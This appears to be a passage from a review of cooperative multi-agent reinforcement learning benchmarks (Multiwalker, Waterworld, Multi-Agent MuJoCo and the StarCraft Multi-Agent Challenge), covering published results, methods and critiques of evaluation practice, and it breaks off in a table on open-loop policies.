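Gupta and colleagues trained agents with local and with global rewards on all three SISL tasks and evaluated both by the global reward. They found that local rewards consistently improved convergence. They present this comparison as learning curves, like most of their results on the physical tasks, and give no final scores for it.

TRPO did better than DDPG on Multiwalker over about 50,000 episodes, in a test with three walkers, a reward of 1 for moving forward and a penalty of 100 for dropping the package. The researchers suspected that outdated stored experience had hurt DDPG, as well as DQN in Pursuit.

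In Multiwalker, recurrent policies, which have memory, did much better than reactive ones, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that the history of observations matters there. In Waterworld, reactive policies did better, which they attributed to the difficulty of training recurrent networks on observations with over 200 numbers. Differences between the tasks' sensors could also explain the results. Waterworld's sensors report the speeds of nearby objects directly, whereas a walker sees only where its neighbours are and must compare successive observations to tell how fast they are moving. Memory also lets a walker average out some of the noise. Both explanations could be true, and testing Waterworld without the speed readings would help separate them.

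The training schemes ranked mostly as they did in Pursuit, with centralised training performing worse than parameter sharing. The exception was Waterworld with recurrent policies, where the two did not differ significantly.

### Adding walkers

One weak walker limits the whole team, because its fall ends the attempt for everyone. If each walker independently fell in 5% of attempts, a team of two would all stay up in 90% of attempts, a team of three in 86%, and a team of ten in 60%. If one walker fell half the time, the team could succeed at most half the time unless the others adjusted their pace to steady it.

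Gupta and colleagues found that performance fell as they trained larger teams. Every walker acts on its own observations, so the same policy can run in a team of any size, but policies trained with a few walkers often failed in larger teams. They therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that get harder, with teams of two to ten walkers:

1. The program draws a team size at random, with most of the weight on teams of two.
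2. It trains the shared policy on that size for a few iterations.
3. When the policy's return at the favoured size passes a threshold, the program shifts the extra weight to the next size.
4. Training ends when the return passes the threshold at every size.

With all nine team sizes in the curriculum, the favoured size would come up about 53% of the time on average, and each of the others about 6%. The policy therefore continues to train with small teams while it learns to walk in larger ones.

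The single policy from this curriculum outperformed policies trained separately for a fixed number of walkers. Gupta and colleagues argue that the variety of team sizes helps learning avoid poor solutions and that the gradual increase in difficulty makes exploration easier. They acknowledge that the curriculum policy also saw more episodes, but training without the curriculum had already converged to a worse result. That makes extra training a less likely explanation, though it doesn't show that the order of the tasks mattered. Training for the same number of episodes on an even mix of team sizes would test whether the order mattered.

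### Parameter sharing since 2017

Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of MADDPG the agents should share. In one variant, all agents shared one policy and one critic. In another, they shared the policy but had separate critics.

On Multiwalker, the variant with separate critics and ordinary MADDPG scored highest after 4 million steps, while the variant with one critic did poorly. Chu and Ye explain that the walkers' rewards were not shared. In the stumble example, a single critic that receives everyone's observations and actions, but no indication of whose value to estimate, has to match both −0.2 and 0.3 from the same input. Their average, 0.05, gives the smallest squared error, so the critic ends up treating local rewards as if they were shared.

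TRPO with parameter sharing scored lower in this experiment, although Chu and Ye thought it might catch up if trained for more episodes. They also set a penalty of 5 for a fall or a drop and a reward of 1 for moving forward, which gave their walkers much less incentive to be careful than those of Gupta and colleagues.

TRPO with parameter sharing and the shared policy with separate critics did best on Waterworld with two swimmers, 50 pieces of food and 50 pieces of poison. Raising the learning rate tenfold made MADDPG and the single-critic variant perform much worse, but the separate-critic variant still scored above 100.

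Terry, Hari and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison in *Parameter Sharing is Surprisingly Useful for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They applied 11 single-agent methods to the SISL tasks, both with parameter sharing and with fully independent learners. They also reran the 2017 methods without finding major differences. Each of their scores is the sum of all agents' rewards.

| Task | Best method with parameter sharing | TRPO with parameter sharing | Random policy |
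|---|---|---|---|
| Waterworld | 74 (Ape-X DDPG, 6,300 episodes) | 19.5 (39,000 episodes) | −6.82 |
| Multiwalker | 41 (PPO, 9,200 episodes) | 20 (29,000 episodes) | −102.05 |

The best method on Waterworld was a newer form of DDPG that, like the best one on Pursuit, reuses stored experience.

Fully independent learning did worse throughout. Terry and colleagues attribute this to non-stationarity, since sharing one network removes the delay while each agent learns how the others have changed. But a shared network also learns from every agent's experience, which gives it three times as much per episode in Multiwalker and five times as much in Waterworld. The comparison doesn't separate these two advantages. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Walker Systems*, Park and Moh tested PPO with teams of two to ten walkers and found that sharing gave comparable performance with less memory.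 They also found that batch size and how much data was reused were critical, which suggests that tuning accounts for some of the differences between studies.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Delays matter when robots have to balance a load together, and Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) use Multiwalker to study them in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They compare agents that receive observations late with agents whose actions take effect late. With a two-step delay of either kind, an agent choosing the action for step 10 knows its observations up to step 8 and its own actions up to step 9. They prove that the two kinds of delay therefore allow the same policies, provided that agents choose their first few actions from the same information.

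Learning is even harder when actions are delayed, because a reward can arrive after the agent has chosen an action but before that action takes effect. Sintes and colleagues therefore trained walkers with delayed observations and successfully transferred what the walkers had learned to delayed actions without further training.

Waterworld has drawn more criticism. *CAMAR* (2025), which introduces a newer benchmark for continuous movement, criticizes Waterworld for having no standard evaluation procedure, not supporting different kinds of agents and keeping the same structure in every run. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing trained policies, addresses part of this by varying the amounts of food and poison after training with PPO. This is easy to do because the length of the sensor observation doesn't depend on the number of objects in the water.

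### How much of the score is individual skill

Multiwalker builds on the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, a single-robot task hard enough to be a benchmark in its own right. The robot earns over 300 points for walking to the far end and loses 100 for falling. Staying upright and moving forward is also much of what a Multiwalker policy has to learn.

A team that stood still and held the package up would score about zero, which is about 102 points above the random policy in the 2020 results. The best policy scored another 41 points by moving the package forward, which no walker can do alone. But walkers with the same steady gait could carry it without reacting to one another, and parameter sharing makes similar gaits likely. A good score therefore shows that the walkers' movements are compatible, but not that any of them adjusts to a partner in trouble. To test that, an experimenter could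 slow one walker down or replace it with one from another training run, then see whether the others adapt.

A swimmer in Waterworld can avoid poison and find food on its own, but it earns almost nothing without a partner. At the current reward values, five swimmers that each touched one piece of food at every step would collect at most 25 points in total. By that measure, a total of 74 must include joint captures, but a total of 19.5 could be reached without any. Joint captures can still happen by accident, when two swimmers each head for the nearest food and it is the same piece. This is fairly likely when a capture takes two swimmers, and much less likely when it takes eight out of 16, as in the 2017 version.

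## One robot with several controllers

Multi-Agent MuJoCo (MAMuJoCo) divides a single robot among several agents, whereas each agent in Multiwalker is a complete robot. In MAMuJoCo, one agent might move the hind leg and another the front leg. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) introduced the suite alongside a learning method. The suite's robots come from well-known single-agent tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which one controller learns to make a simulated body run, hop or swim.

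Until then, researchers had tested multi-agent methods with continuous actions mainly on the particle world, and Peng and colleagues thought this lack of variety was slowing progress. Among the alternatives, RoboCup's soccer simulator had no easily configurable interface for MARL, and a MuJoCo soccer game did not work as a purely cooperative task. Dividing one robot also let them study coordination without the spatial exploration that separate robots would need.

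They had a practical reason too. Signals inside a real robot can be late or noisy, and connections can fail. A leg that acts on its own sensors might keep working when it loses contact with the rest of the body.

### From joints to agents

Peng and colleagues represent the robot as a graph in which the joints are points and the body segments are the lines between them. They cut the graph into parts that don't overlap and give each part to an agent. At every step, an agent sets the force of the motor at each of its joints by choosing a number between −1 and 1.

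An agent always observes its own joints. A setting called $k$ determines how many steps beyond them the agent can see along the graph. It also observes the body segments attached to any joint it can see. The experimenter can include positions, velocities and outside forces in these observations, and can also let every agent observe the torso.

HalfCheetah, a flat robot with two legs, is a convenient example. Its six joints form a chain:

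hind ankle – hind knee – hind hip – front hip – front knee – front ankle

The torso is the segment between the two hips. In the 2×3 split, two agents control three joints each, and in the 6×1 split, six agents control one joint each. The table leaves out the front leg, which mirrors the hind leg.

| Split | Agent | Joints it sees at k = 0 | Joints added at k = 1 | k needed to see all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
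| 2×3 | Hind leg | All three in the hind leg | Front hip | 3 |
| 6×1 | Hind hip | Hind hip | Hind knee, front hip | 3 |
| 6×1 | Hind knee | Hind knee | Hind ankle, hind hip | 4 |
| 6×1 | Hind ankle | Hind ankle | Hind knee | 5 |

In the 2×3 split, both agents observe the torso even at $k=0$, because each controls a hip. In the 6×1 split, the ankle agents don't observe it until $k=2$. Recent work often uses $k=1$, as *Sim2O* (2026) does for HalfCheetah and three other robots.

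The agents share the reward from the original single-robot task. For HalfCheetah, it is

$$r=\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t}-0.1\,\lVert\mathbf u\rVert^2,$$

the robot's forward speed minus a charge for effort, where $\mathbf u$ lists all six motor commands. A robot running at a speed of 5 with every motor at full force earns $5-0.6=4.4$ per step, or 4,400 over an episode of 1,000 steps. This holds for both splits, so moving from 2×3 to 6×1 changes the number of learners and what each one sees but not the robot or its goal. (Peng and colleagues' list of rewards gives the six-agent version a different formula, identical to the one for a humanoid robot. This is probably a copying error, since their rule is to reuse the original reward.)

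Other tasks divide the robot less evenly. In the two-agent Humanoid, one agent controls nine joints and the other eight. In Reacher, two agents move an arm towards a target that only one of them can see. ManyAgent Swimmer is a snake-like robot that can have as many agents as the computer's memory allows.

### FACMAC

FACMAC is an actor-critic method, like MADDPG, but its critic has a different structure. Each MADDPG critic takes in the whole state and every agent's action at once, which becomes harder to learn from as the team grows. FACMAC trains one critic for the team and builds it from smaller parts, as QMIX does:

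$$Q_{\mathrm{tot}}=g\big(s,\;Q_1(\tau_1,u_1),\dots,Q_N(\tau_N,u_N)\big)$$

Each $Q_i$ depends only on one agent's history and action, and the mixing network $g$ combines them using the full state. QMIX has to restrict its mixing network because its agents choose actions by maximising their own values. In FACMAC, separate policy networks choose the actions, so $g$ can take any form. The standard version of FACMAC keeps QMIX's restriction, but Peng and colleagues also tested a version without it. Agents trained with the unrestricted critic learned a predator-prey task that penalised lone catches, while those trained with standard FACMAC or MADDPG learned nothing useful.

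The second change concerns how the critic trains the policies. When MADDPG updates one agent, it takes the other agents' actions from stored experience. FACMAC instead uses the action that every agent's current policy $\mu_i$ would choose:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\boldsymbol\mu\;\nabla_{\boldsymbol\mu}Q_{\mathrm{tot}}(\boldsymbol\tau,\mu_1(\tau_1),\dots,\mu_N(\tau_N),s)\big]$$

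Suppose the critic's estimate for two agents with actions $u_1$ and $u_2$ is $u_1u_2$, so its slope with respect to $u_1$ is $u_2$. If the second agent chose −0.5 in the stored experience but would now choose 0.5, MADDPG uses the stored action and lowers $u_1$, which reduces the estimate for the agents' current actions. FACMAC uses the current action instead, so it raises $u_1$.

Peng and colleagues describe their gradient as optimising over the joint action instead of one agent's action at a time. But for a smooth critic, the slope of the joint action is a list of the slopes for each agent, so the real difference is that FACMAC uses up-to-date actions for the partners. When the critic is a plain sum, one agent's slope doesn't depend on what the others do, which is why the two gradients are then the same, as Peng and colleagues note.

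Over seven seeds, FACMAC learned faster than MADDPG and reached higher returns on all three tasks tested: a Humanoid that walks, a Humanoid that stands up, and a Swimmer with ten agents controlling two joints each. The gap was largest on the Swimmer. Using current actions made no difference in a two-agent Swimmer but helped the factored critic with ten agents.

The factored critic seems to have mattered more than the rest of the method. COMIX, a version of QMIX adapted to continuous actions, performed about as well as FACMAC without using policy networks. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer methods such as HATRPO and HAPPO, described below, also outperform MADDPG on this suite. However, the agents in these tests had no memory and saw only their own joints, which is relevant to later criticism of the suite.

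### Updating agents in turn

MAMuJoCo soon became a common test for methods that update agents one after another. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show why simultaneous updates can fail. Two agents each draw a number from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean that the agent learns. Both receive the product of the two numbers as their reward. The paper's limit on policy updates lets each mean move by at most 1 in one update.

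| Stage | Agent 1's mean | Agent 2's mean | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Both update at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Agent 1 updates, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

Agent 1 moves up because its partner has a positive mean, and agent 2 moves down because its partner has a negative mean. Either move alone would have raised the reward to 0.19, but together they lower it. If agent 2 updates after agent 1, it moves up instead.

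Running the robot again after each agent's update would be slow, so Kuba and colleagues reuse the same batch of experience. When agent $m$ updates, they multiply the team's advantage by a correction for the agents that have already changed:

$$M_m=\left(\prod_{j<m}\frac{\pi_j^{\mathrm{new}}(a_j\mid s)}{\pi_j^{\mathrm{old}}(a_j\mid s)}\right)A(s,\mathbf a)$$

An action in the batch therefore gets more weight if the earlier agents' new policies make their parts of it more likely. The program picks a new random order of agents for each round of updates. Kuba and colleagues prove that an exact version of this procedure never lowers the team's return and ends with policies that no agent can improve alone. These policies may not be the best possible. In the climbing game, neither agent can improve alone on the pair of actions that earns 7, although another pair earns 11.

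Two practical methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, extend TRPO and PPO by updating the agents in turn. Both beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG on every MAMuJoCo task tested, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. However, IPPO and MAPPO used one network for all the agents, while HATRPO and HAPPO gave each agent its own, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from updating in turn.

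Kuba and colleagues argue that different body parts need different policies. They give an example with a single state in which half the agents must choose 0 and the other half must choose 1. With four agents, separate policies can always succeed, but the best shared policy succeeds only one time in eight. The example assumes that the shared network cannot tell the agents apart. If the network received each agent's number as input, as is usual, it could learn the right action for each agent.

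Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, found that small changes can build up in the correction because it multiplies one ratio for each earlier agent. If 16 agents each make their recorded action 20% more likely, the last agent's correction is $1.2^{16}$, or about 18.5. In their tests of HAPPO, the variance of the corrected advantage started at 1 for the first agent and peaked at around 100 in the six-agent HalfCheetah and at over a million in the 17-agent Humanoid.

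To address this, they capped the product at 1, which kept the variance near 1. The capped version of HAPPO performed best overall on nine MAMuJoCo tasks. It also beat the original on five of six tasks when there was less data, from half as many parallel simulations.

Le and Ta gave every agent its own network in all the methods, including MAPPO, so their comparison separates the effect of updating agents in turn from the effect of separate networks, which earlier work had mixed together. Their capped version of HATRPO beat the original on all nine tasks, and they describe it as comparable to MAPPO. The original HATRPO therefore seems to have lost the clear lead it had over MAPPO in 2021. This suggests that separate networks produced part of that lead, although differences in tuning could also have contributed.

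Feng, Xing and colleagues (2023) point out in *FP3O* that these methods lose their guarantee of steady improvement when agents share a network, because updating one agent also changes the others' policies.

Researchers also disagree about whether the order in which agents learn matters. Kuba and colleagues reported a benefit from random ordering, but Le and Ta saw little difference between random and fixed orders on the two tasks they checked. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026) instead examines the order in which agents act. It groups a robot's six joints into three pairs, which leaves six possible orders to compare instead of 720.

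### Learning from recorded movement

In offline learning, agents learn from a fixed set of recordings, without trying actions themselves. This suits robots, which can break while learning by trial and error. It also raises a coordination problem, because the recordings may contain several good gaits. If the hind leg's controller copies one gait and the front leg's controller copies another, the robot may fall.

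In *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) address this with MAC-Flow, which first learns a model of all the agents' actions together, then trains a separate policy for each agent to imitate its part of the model while also seeking a high return. They compared it with six other methods on MAMuJoCo recordings of varying quality. The table shows some of their results, averaged over six seeds. MA-CQL extends a single-agent method, and MADiff uses a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise.

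| Robot and recordings | MA-CQL | MADiff | MAC-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 4,590 | 4,711 | 4,650 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3,189 | 2,650 | 4,359 |
| Hopper, expert | 3,359 | 2,853 | 3,592 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 31 | 936 | 1,166 |
| Ant, expert | 2,082 | 2,060 | 2,060 |
| Ant, medium replay | 435 | 1,295 | 1,498 |

Six of the seven methods scored between 2,047 and 2,082 on the expert recordings for Ant, a four-legged robot, so this test barely distinguishes them. The methods differ far more on the "medium replay" recordings. Over all 12 sets of recordings, MAC-Flow averaged 2,749 and MADiff averaged 2,430.

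*STAIRS-Former* (2026) uses another offline test, in which agents learn several tasks from recordings. Each task disables one of HalfCheetah's six agents. This makes a fixed gait less useful, because the remaining joints may need to move differently when an ankle is disabled than when a hip is.

### How much coordination a robot needs

*Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (2026) gives the usual argument for the suite, that agents moving the same body have to coordinate to make it walk. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, question whether such coordination takes the kind of reasoning a Dec-POMDP is supposed to require. They used MaBrax, a version of MAMuJoCo written in JAX, a library that speeds up simulation and training. Each agent observes the angles and velocities of its own joints and its immediate neighbours' joints.

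Tessera and colleagues trained reactive and recurrent IPPO agents on five robots for 10 million steps, with 16 seeds. Overall, the reactive agents did better. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, because they tried 32 learning rates for each kind of network on every robot.

Their explanation is that an agent can already work out the best force to apply from what it senses of its own body. A knee's angle and velocity, for example, indicate how far the leg is through its stride, so the agent doesn't need to remember how the stride began. They add that agents have little reason to model distant partners they can't see.

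This may also explain why memory helped in Multiwalker but not in MaBrax. Walkers have to infer their neighbours' speed from successive observations, while MaBrax agents observe the velocities directly.

Tessera and colleagues then removed all observations. These "blind" agents couldn't see their own joints or even the time step, but they still earned non-trivial returns on several robots. Blind agents cannot respond to a partner, so they must have earned these returns through behaviour that doesn't depend on what the partner does.

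How damaging this is depends on the robot. In the original suite, the rewards for Hopper and Ant include one point per step on top of forward speed, so a robot that stayed upright without moving could collect close to 1,000 points in an episode. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, so the robot has to move to get a good return. A blind agent without memory would also struggle to produce a regular gait, because it has to draw its actions from the same distribution at every step. A blind recurrent agent could at least use its memory to track time.

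The results for reactive agents show that memory isn't needed to do well on these robots with this method, but not that the agents can ignore one another. Two legs can coordinate closely because they learned together, even if neither has memory. Pairing a hind-leg controller from one training run with a front-leg controller from another would test this. If the robot fell, the legs must have relied on a convention from their own training run.

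Learning to coordinate the legs can also be difficult. *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) finds that IPPO struggles on six MAMuJoCo tasks and attributes this to adjacent joints, which make the result of one agent's action depend heavily on its neighbours' policies. *MA2QL* (2022) similarly suggests that non-stationarity is worse with these robots than in the particle world. The suite can therefore be a demanding test of learning together, even if the trained policies need little reasoning about partners.

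Tessera and colleagues tested only IPPO with separate networks, so their results don't show how shared networks or centralised critics would behave. Tessera and colleagues' 2026 audit of 37 tasks also includes MaBrax.

They also warn against versions of these tasks in which every agent sees the whole robot. Zhao, Rantala and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning*, show how little then separates a team from a single controller. If a single controller chooses each joint's action independently given the state $s$, its policy is a product of one policy per agent, so

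$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)=\sum_i\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s).$$

When the agents share a reward and use the same advantage estimate, the controller's policy gradient is the sum of the agents' gradients. Dividing the robot among agents therefore substantially affects policy-gradient learning only when it also limits what each agent sees.

### Differing agents and the single-controller score

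Still, the suite's agents have different jobs, since a hip and an ankle affect a stride differently, and they constantly push and pull on one another through the body. The particle world's cooperative tasks largely lack both features. *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) makes the agents differ even more by changing the gear ratios of the joints in HalfCheetah and Walker, so the same command produces different forces in different joints.

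Each robot also has a long record of scores from single controllers, which Peng and colleagues considered a useful reference. *Centralized Cooperative Exploration Policy for Continuous Control Tasks* (2023) reports such scores for six methods after 1 million steps. The table lists them next to MAC-Flow's highest score on any of its four sets of recordings.

| Robot | Single controller, lowest to highest method | MAC-Flow, highest score |
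|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,681 to 11,945 | 5,140 |
| Hopper | 2,709 to 3,636 | 3,592 |
| Ant | 909 to 5,630 | 2,060 |

MAC-Flow nearly matches the best single controller on Hopper but gets less than half its score on the other two robots. The comparison is rough because the single controllers learned by controlling the robot, whereas MAC-Flow learned from recordings whose quality affects its score. Scores also depend heavily on the method used, and the best single controller on HalfCheetah scored more than three times as much as the worst. A fair test would train one method on the same robot for the same number of steps, first with one controller and then with two and six.

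*MUSIC* (2026), which is outside the suite, provides a closer comparison. It trains two simulated hands to press keys, using either one policy for both hands or one for each. All the policies receive the same observations. The separate policies learned faster and performed better at the end of training, which *MUSIC* attributes to each having fewer actions to choose. Without information about which keys each hand should press, however, one hand could increase its own reward by staying away from the keys, and the single policy did better.

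Zhao and colleagues tested the robustness argument on a real robot, an arm on a moving base. They compared a single controller, two agents that both saw everything, and two agents that each had a partial view. All three arrangements worked under normal conditions. When the researchers disabled the arm and disturbed it, only the agents with partial views still completed the task.

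## Unit battles against a scripted enemy

StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game in which players build an economy, raise an army and fight. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a suite of battles that uses only the game's micromanagement, the players' term for moment-to-moment control of individual soldiers. In each battle, a separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game controls the other side. The agents share one reward, so each battle is a cooperative task and a Dec-POMDP. Samvelyan and colleagues chose cooperative tasks deliberately, noting that they spare researchers from having to decide which opponents to test against.

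### What an agent sees and does

An agent sees only what is within a distance of nine from its own unit. For each teammate or enemy in that range, it receives the distance, relative position, health, type and shield (an extra layer of protection that some units have). An agent can't tell a dead teammate from one out of range, because neither appears in its observation.

The agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy. Healing units choose a teammate to heal instead of an enemy to attack. The number of actions therefore grows with the size of the armies, from 7 in a battle against one enemy to 70 in a battle against 64. Each decision lasts eight game steps, or half a second of game time.

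Agents can attack only enemies within a distance of six. Without this limit, an agent could order an attack on a distant enemy and StarCraft would automatically move the unit there. Samvelyan and colleagues also switched off the reflex that makes an idle unit shoot back. At every step, the environment gives each agent a list of its legal actions, called an action mask, and the learning code rules out all others. The mask keeps agents from wasting trials on impossible attacks, but it also shows them which enemies are in range.

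### Reward and win rate

The default reward counts the damage done to the enemy, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning. The program then rescales it so that a perfect battle earns about 20. If the enemy has $n$ units with a combined health and shield of $H$, the return is

$$20\times\frac{\text{damage}+10\,\text{kills}+200\,\text{win}}{H+10n+200},$$

where "win" is 1 or 0.

A StarCraft marine has 45 health points, so against six marines the denominator is $270+60+200=530$. A team that kills five and leaves the sixth with one health point loses the battle but still earns $20\times(269+50)/530$, or about 12. A team can therefore average a return of 12 without ever winning, which is a good reason to report the win rate instead. Samvelyan and colleagues pause training every 10,000 steps and play 32 test battles without exploration. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat,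 so a team can't do well by running away.

Healing complicates the reward further. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) introduced an open-source imitation of SMAC that runs without StarCraft. In its MMM2 battle, each side has a medivac, an aircraft that heals allied units. The agents learned to kill the enemy medivac last. They also stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that it could heal them, then damaged them again for more reward. Their average return was 24.63, although the intended maximum was 20. In the original SMAC, according to Michalski and colleagues, enemy healing instead reduces the agents' reward, which penalises them for something they didn't do.

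### Why focused fire wins

Samvelyan and colleagues name several skills that the battles should require. One is focusing fire, or attacking the same enemy with several units until it dies. Suppose that five marines face six, all are in range of one another and shoot at the same moment, and a marine dies after five hits. The six enemies spread their shots as evenly as possible. The table shows how many marines are alive after each round.

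| Round | Five focus: team / enemy | Five spread: team / enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| 2 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 6 |
| 3 | 5 / 3 | 5 / 6 |
| 4 | 5 / 2 | 1 / 6 |
| 5 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 6 |
| 6 | 4 / 0 | – |

A wounded marine shoots as well as a healthy one, so only kills reduce the enemy's fire. If the team's five marines all shoot at the same target, they kill one of the six enemy units per round. The enemy side then fires $6+5+4+3+2+1=21$ shots in the whole battle, four fewer than it needs to kill all five marines. If the team spreads its fire instead, it lands 20 hits in four rounds without killing any enemy units.

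Agents can focus too much fire on one enemy. If ten marines shoot an enemy that five hits would kill, they waste half their shots, which players call overkill. Two groups of five would kill two enemies in the same time, but the agents have to divide the targets without sending messages.

The value of focusing fire also depends on the enemy. If the six marines also focused their fire, and used any spare shots on the next target, the five would lose with three enemies still alive. In SMAC's battle of five marines against six, a scripted team that always attacked the closest enemy together won none of its 1,000 games. Marines in the game have to walk into range first, and their enemies are unlikely to spread their shots so evenly.

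Another skill is kiting, or retreating between shots. In one battle, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which fight hand to hand and would win at close quarters. The stalkers have to repeatedly shoot and then back away while their weapons reload, for at least 100 steps. Backing away earns no immediate reward, so the agents must learn to value a reward that comes much later. In another battle, "corridor", six zealots can beat 24 zerglings, which are small and fast, by blocking a narrow passage so that the zerglings can't surround them.

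### The enemy's single order

Samvelyan and colleagues set the game's built-in AI to "very difficult". Michalski and colleagues doubted that the setting had any effect, because the enemy units behaved so simply. They had agents act at random on three maps and changed the difficulty level while keeping the random seed fixed. The rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. Removing the AI player from the game also changed nothing.

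The enemy units follow a single order written into each map file, which is to march towards a point, usually where the agents start, and attack anything on the way. Each unit still picks its targets automatically, so the enemy is dangerous, especially when it has more or better units. But it has no plan for the battle and never adapts to what the agents do.

### The first results

The table lists the 14 battles, usually called maps, that Samvelyan and colleagues used in 2019, and the percentage of test games that three learning methods and the scripted team won on each.

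| Map | Agents' team | Enemy | IQL | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2s_vs_1sc` | 2 stalkers | 1 spine crawler | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| `2s3z` | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | Same | 75 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| `3s5z` | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | Same | 10 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| `1c3s5z` | 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | Same | 21 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| `10m_vs_11m` | 10 marines | 11 marines | 34 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
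| `2c_vs_64zg` | 2 colossi | 64 zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| `bane_vs_bane` | 20 zerglings, 4 banelings | Same | 99 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| `5m_vs_6m` | 5 marines | 6 marines | 49 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| `3s_vs_5z` | 3 stalkers | 5 zealots | 45 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 6 hydralisks | 8 zealots | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| `27m_vs_30m` | 27 marines | 30 marines | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
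| `MMM2` | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines | 1 medivac, 3 marauders, 8 marines | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| `corridor` | 6 zealots | 24 zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The script won no games on nine of the maps, so the suite required more than having units attack the nearest enemy together. The two value-decomposition methods, VDN and QMIX, did much better than independent Q-learning (IQL) on most maps. COMA, an actor-critic method with a central critic, did worst overall of the learning methods.

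Not every map was a good test of learning. On `bane_vs_bane`, IQL beat QMIX. Michalski and colleagues later took a policy saved at the very start of its training in SMAClite and ran it on the original version of that map, where it already earned a return of 18.97 out of 20.

### From standard test to solved test

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of QMIX, expressed the hope that SMAC would become a standard benchmark, and it quickly did. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 and found that only the particle world rivalled SMAC in popularity. Half of the papers tested their methods in just one environment, as Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) note in *JaxMARL*, so many methods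 were tested only on SMAC.

Scores rose just as quickly. Gorsane and colleagues collected the best published win rate for each year on 14 of the most popular maps. By 2021, the best win rate was at or near 100% on most of these maps and around 80 to 90% on the few others. This left new methods little room to improve, so researchers could no longer use the suite to tell which of the strong methods was better.

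Part of the rise came from more training. Most papers trained for two million steps, but later ones used far more. Gorsane and colleagues also found that papers reported very different results for the same method on the same map. The game version and training length explained some of the variation in QMIX's reported win rate on `MMM2`, but differences remained between papers that matched on these and every other reported detail. An improvement over a number copied from an earlier paper may therefore come from the setup rather than the new method.

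### How the choice of maps changes a ranking

SMAC has 23 maps, and no rule fixes which ones a paper must use. To show how this choice can distort a comparison, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original 2019 data, which has five runs of each method on 14 maps. On all 14 maps, they confirmed that QMIX was better than VDN. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a number and mix common in the literature, QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN even learned faster.

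The 2019 win rates show how this happened. Gorsane and colleagues had kept `corridor`, `bane_vs_bane`, `2s_vs_1sc`, `6h_vs_8z`, `3s_vs_5z` and `5m_vs_6m`.

| Maps counted | VDN, average win rate | QMIX, average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 53.4% | 65.3% |
| The chosen six | 59.2% | 57.7% |
| The other eight | 49.1% | 71.0% |

QMIX's lead adds up to 166 percentage points over all 14 maps, and 154 of those come from `MMM2`, `27m_vs_30m` and `2c_vs_64zg`. On the other 11 maps, the two methods are nearly level. The chosen six include none of the three maps where QMIX gains most of its lead. Of the 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14, 462 (15%) leave out all three.

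QMIX has a large advantage over VDN on those three maps, but the re-analysis shows that its overall lead on SMAC depends on them. An average also hides which maps are too easy or too hard to separate the methods. Both methods win every game on `2s_vs_1sc` and almost none on `corridor`, so adding more maps like these makes any two methods look more alike. Gorsane and colleagues recommend that the designers of a suite fix the set of maps, so that researchers can't choose it after seeing their results.

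### Winning by the clock

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found a deeper problem than high scores by training agents that could observe only their own agent number and the current time step. They call these policies open-loop because events in the battle don't affect the agents' choices. Such an agent can learn to walk left for the first five steps and then attack enemy 3, but it cannot see whether enemy 3 is still alive. The algorithms could still use the full state during training, as usual.

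Ellis and colleagues first tried this with MAPPO, then used QMIX on the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved. They report the win rates as training curves, which fall into four groups.

| How the open-loop agents did | Maps |
|---|---|
| As well as MAPPO agents with normal observations | `2s3z`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z`, `bane_vs_bane` |
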